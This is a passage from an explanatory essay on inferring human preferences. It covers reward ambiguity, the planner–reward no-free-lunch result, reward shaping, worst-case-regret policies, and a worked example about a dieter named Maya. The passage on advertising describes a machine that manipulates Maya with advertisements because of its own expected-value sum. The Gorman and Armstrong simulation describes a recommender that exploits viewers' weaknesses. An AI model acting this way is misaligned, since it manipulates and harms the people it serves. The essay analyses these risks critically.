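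The result about opposites is firmer. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the example of the woman who wants to get soaked, takes only a few extra symbols in any ordinary programming language, which is enough to make simplicity a poor guide to what someone wants.

Other versions of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Penalising complexity only in the reward favours indifference, whose reward is about as simple as a reward can be, and penalising it only in the planner favours perfect rationality.

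### Predicting someone and acting for her

To predict a person, a machine uses the planner and the reward together. To act for her, it keeps the reward and replaces her planner with its own, which is usually better at getting results. Call the machine's planner *m*. Two pairs can make the same prediction,

*p*₁(*R*₁) = *p*₂(*R*₂),

while *m*(*R*₁) and *m*(*R*₂) are completely different. If the machine accepts perfect rationality, it will do whatever she would have done, and leave the umbrella at home on Mondays. If it accepts perfect anti-rationality, it will do anything except what she would have done. If it accepts indifference, it has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

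The same gap appears in a less extreme example. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can always fit a noisily rational person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it. If she eats cake on four evenings out of seven and fruit on the other three, the rewards are log(4/7) ≈ −0.56 for cake and log(3/7) ≈ −0.85 for fruit. These rewards predict exactly how often she chooses each, but a machine that maximises them will serve cake every evening.

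Regret is how much worse an action is than the best available one, measured by the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever a machine does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the largest possible. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which the machine incurs if it picks an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Choosing by coin toss guarantees a regret of no more than 1, and no other policy guarantees less.

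*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof for two possible worlds that produce the same records but in which different actions are best. A machine that sees only the records behaves the same way in both worlds, so its chances of choosing correctly in each add up to at most 1. It therefore fails at least half the time in one of them, however long the records are.

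The wrong planner can also make a machine less helpful in practice. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), researchers trained machines to help simulated people build a structure, using eight different models of how people behave. The machines trained with models of rational or noisily rational people gave the least help.

### Which changes to a reward are harmless

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call ambiguity about rewards unproblematic for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, if the purpose is to find the best thing to do, doubling all the rewards makes no difference.

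So is potential-based shaping, which attaches a bonus Φ to each state and pays the difference whenever the state changes:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

Here γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Suppose there is no discounting and the bonus for being in the kitchen is 5. A household robot then gains 5 points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses 5 whenever it leaves. If it ends the day in the hall, the gains and losses cancel, whatever route it took, so the best route is the same as before.

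A similar change can be harmful if the bonus depends on the action instead of on where the action leads. Suppose the left-hand door opens into the kitchen, and the robot gains 5 points for going through that door and loses 5 for leaving the kitchen. In this house, the gain and loss cancel, so the robot's best behaviour stays the same. But if builders move the kitchen and the left-hand door now opens into a cupboard, the robot can gain 5 points every time it enters the cupboard without losing them when it leaves. Rawat and Rust show that rewards of this kind can be indistinguishable in the environment where a machine learned them but favour different behaviour in a new one.

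Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a new environment differs from the old one in enough places, the learned reward may be almost unconstrained in the new one. They assume that a reward can depend on what an action leads to. For example, suppose a café's dish of the day is soup half the time and curry half the time, and a woman orders it without knowing which she will get. Her orders depend only on the average value of the two dishes. If that average is 5, soup could be worth 10 to her and curry 0, or the other way round. If the café stops making curry, she should order the dish of the day under the first reward function and eat elsewhere under the second. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour doesn't determine rewards in situations the person never encounters.

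A machine that acts for someone will often change her environment, so these ambiguities are hard to avoid. Watching her in more than one environment can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, and note that some predictions about new environments are the same for every reward that fits. But these results assume that we know how she plans. If the planner is also unknown, a planner-reward pair and its opposite will predict the same behavior in every environment.

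The comparisons that companies use to train chatbots have a similar problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers people who choose between two answers without studying them closely. If they choose each answer half the time, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose answer A is the best, B second and C worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60%, but C's faults are obvious beside B, so they prefer B to C 88%. The standard method infers how much better an answer is from how often people choose it. It ranks B first because B beats C so easily, even though A is better and most people prefer it to B. Xing proves that no amount of further comparison can separate how good the answers are from how closely people looked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that a machine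 trained on such choices may be useful even if its learned reward doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

Sometimes a machine can learn what someone likes best and little more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If we assume only that her choices eventually become about as good as her best option, we can learn which option that is, but not how she values the rest. If she likes thrillers best, a machine could learn to recommend them, but it wouldn't know whether to suggest a comedy or a western when there are no thrillers left.

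### The dieter and the cake

Maya is on a diet, but when there is cake in the house she eats it four evenings out of seven. One reading is that she loves cake and doesn't care much about the diet. Another is that she wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. Suppose both readings predict everything she does equally well. Two machines with these readings could not bet against each other about what Maya would do, whereas Brown and Jones could bet against each other about Ella.

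One of these machines does her shopping. It can keep cake in the house, remove it, or ask her each day whether she wants some. The table shows how good each policy is for her under each interpretation.

| Policy | She loves cake | She gives in to it | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock cake | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Remove cake | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Let her decide daily | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 2 |

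If the machine stocks cake and she was giving in to temptation, she gets 3 instead of 9, a regret of 6. If it removes the cake and she loves cake, she gets 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8. Letting her decide is not the best policy on either reading, but its regret is never more than 2. It also has the highest average payoff at even odds, and more generally when the probability that she loves cake is between 1/4 and 2/3.

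A machine that assumes noisy rationality would not detect the problem. Maya chooses cake more often than not, so it would infer that she prefers cake and keep the cupboard full. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that this assumption reliably leads to the right policy only for people who take their best action most often. If Maya is giving in to temptation, the action she takes most often is not her best one, so the machine can't rely on the assumption.

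Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that a machine should consider every reward that fits the evidence and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. In this case, that means letting Maya decide. If that loss is still too great, they recommend gathering more evidence when it is available. If the readings are equally likely, a machine that knew the true one would average 9.5 points, so finding out would be worth up to 2 points to Maya.

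The case for letting Maya decide depends on how well she decides. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes a similar point about machines that people can switch off. If a machine is unsure what someone wants, it has a reason to let her decide, but that reason is weaker if she chooses badly. If the machine asks Maya in the morning, she may decide sensibly on either reading. If she is prone to temptation and it asks at nine in the evening with the cake on the table, letting her decide might be worth only 4. The average would then fall to 6, and stocking cake would be better.

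The averages are also meaningful only if a point is worth the same on both readings. If every value in the "loves cake" column is multiplied by ten, a cake-lover should still want the same things, but stocking cake now averages 51.5 and letting her decide only 43.5. Rescaling the values within one interpretation can therefore reverse the result when a machine averages across two. To avoid this, the machine needs to measure everything else against something Maya values equally on both readings, such as a good night's sleep, but it can't identify what that is from her cake-eating alone.

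### Is the indeterminacy still benign?

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales seems about right for a friend who only wants to describe Maya or predict what she will eat, since either reading will do. It isn't right for the machine that does her shopping, because the reading it acts on determines whether her cupboard is full or empty, which is more than a difference in notation.

Someone who thinks no fact makes either reading correct could reply that the machine can't be wrong. Regret compares an action with the best one according to the true reward, and on this view Maya has no true reward. That is a fair objection to the word "regret", but the machine's action still affects Maya. If it picks a reading arbitrarily, something that matters to her will depend on an incidental detail of its programming.

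The reply does affect how we should justify letting her decide. Averaging the readings at even odds makes sense if one of them is true and the machine's evidence doesn't settle which. If neither is true, it is hard to say what those odds represent. Lazzati and Metelli's rule needs no probabilities, so someone who denies that there is a fact about which reading is true can still follow it to avoid straying too far from either.

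A machine that acts for someone can also change what she does. Suppose the machine shows Maya advertisements until she eats cake every evening. She may now want cake, or she may still want what she always did and the advertisements have overridden those wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions can fit everything she does before and after. They define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, measured by her own reward. Whether the machine has overridden Maya's wishes therefore depends on which reward it attributes to her.

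A machine could choose to advertise to Maya even if it thought the convenient description unlikely. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 8 to her on either description. After the advertisements, her life is worth 50 if she really wants what they made her pursue, and 7 if she doesn't. A machine that gives the convenient description a probability of only 5% will calculate that advertising is worth 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 7 = 9.15. It will advertise because this is more than 8.

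### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic, because people's values are connected. Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he thinks the can contains tuna. If we already know that he hates anchovies, we can infer that he has probably made a mistake. We can also predict what people would want in situations they have never faced. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he knows nothing about how this person behaves around scorpions.

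He explains this by distinguishing what people value for its own sake from what they value for its effects. The value of an outcome is

value = intrinsic value + expected effect on other things the person values.

Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine would reduce her chance of flu from 10% to 4%, and having flu is 50 points worse for her than not having it. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 points to her. A machine that records only how much she wants each thing might infer that she enjoys being vaccinated. If it also records why she wants the vaccine, it can infer that she would welcome other ways of avoiding flu.

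The same approach could help with Maya. If she pays for a gym, worries about her blood pressure and hopes to see her grandchildren grow up, a machine could work out that eating less cake would serve several things she values. This is good evidence, and it is how her friends would reason. But if the machine learns those other values from her behaviour, it needs a planner to do so. De Font-Reaulx's formula also works equally well if we change the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, because the value of everything else changes sign too and the connections between her values remain intact. A consistently perverse Miriam would want flu and therefore object to vaccines, but always choose what she wanted least. To rule out this possibility, the machine needs at least one assumption about what Miriam wants or how she chooses. De Font-Reaulx shows how much the machine can infer from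 one such assumption, which is useful when the assumption is as safe as "people don't want flu".

He leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs. Someone may want to smoke only because they think smoking is nearly harmless. A machine with this information can predict that they would stop wanting to smoke if they learned the truth, but that doesn't settle whether the machine should buy them cigarettes today.

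### Evidence other than choices

The theorem gives the observer only behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might better distinguish between interpretations. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing as if he had a very strong hand. Alice stays in, and her choice fits two opposite desires. She may want to win money and be relying on the low odds of four tens, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has them.

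We could learn which story is true from her decision procedure. If it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and keeps her in the game when that chance is above half, she probably wants the money. If it calculates her chance from Bob's manner and keeps her in when that chance is below half, she probably wants Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we correctly identify what the parts of the procedure represent. It also assumes that Alice is trying to get what she wants, an assumption Ku's proposal for reading values from a brain also needed.

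Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose and where they look. In one experiment, 25 people made nearly 32,000 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried about 350 times as much information about the size of the difference as a single choice did. If Maya reaches for the cake without hesitating, we can infer that it attracts her strongly. But we can't infer from her speed whether she loves it or is giving in to temptation, because it would attract her strongly either way.

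Schwarzer and colleagues infer rewards without modelling the planner. They train a program on examples of behaviour with known rewards, and it learns to infer rewards from new behaviour, including clumsy attempts at a task. With enough data, this works as well as any method could, provided people behave the same way in training and afterwards. It suits tasks in which an experimenter sets the goal, such as moving an object to a given place. To apply it to Maya, someone would first need to label many dieters as cake-lovers or as people who give in to temptation, and the machine would learn that person's assumptions from the labels.

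A machine that learns more about a person's weaknesses may serve her worse. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of video recommendations, one system started with information about viewers' preferences but not their weaknesses. As it learned their weaknesses, it got viewers to watch more of its videos and left them worse off.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* points out that reliable statements of preference or well-chosen experiments can distinguish between worlds that past records can't. The machine could ask Maya, or remove the cake for a month and ask whether she was glad. For most purposes it should do that. But if it treats her answer as reliable, it is assuming something about how her behaviour relates to her desires.

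### Acting only where the readings agree

A cautious machine might act only when the same action is best under every reading. But if it had to consider every reading that fits Maya's behaviour, it could never act, because any action is bad under some reward function. It must first rule out readings such as the one on which Maya is perfectly anti-rational, which it can't do by observation.

Even with only two readings left, the rule gives no guidance about the cake. If Maya loves cake, stocking it is the best policy, letting her decide is second and removing it is worst. If she is giving in to temptation, the order is reversed. No policy ranks above another on both readings, so letting her decide is a compromise and not the best policy on either.

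The machine may do better to look for new options. Suppose it could buy a single slice every Saturday, worth 9 to Maya if she loves cake and 8 if she eats it because she gives in to temptation. On either reading, this would be better for her than deciding each day, so the machine could do it without knowing why she eats cake.
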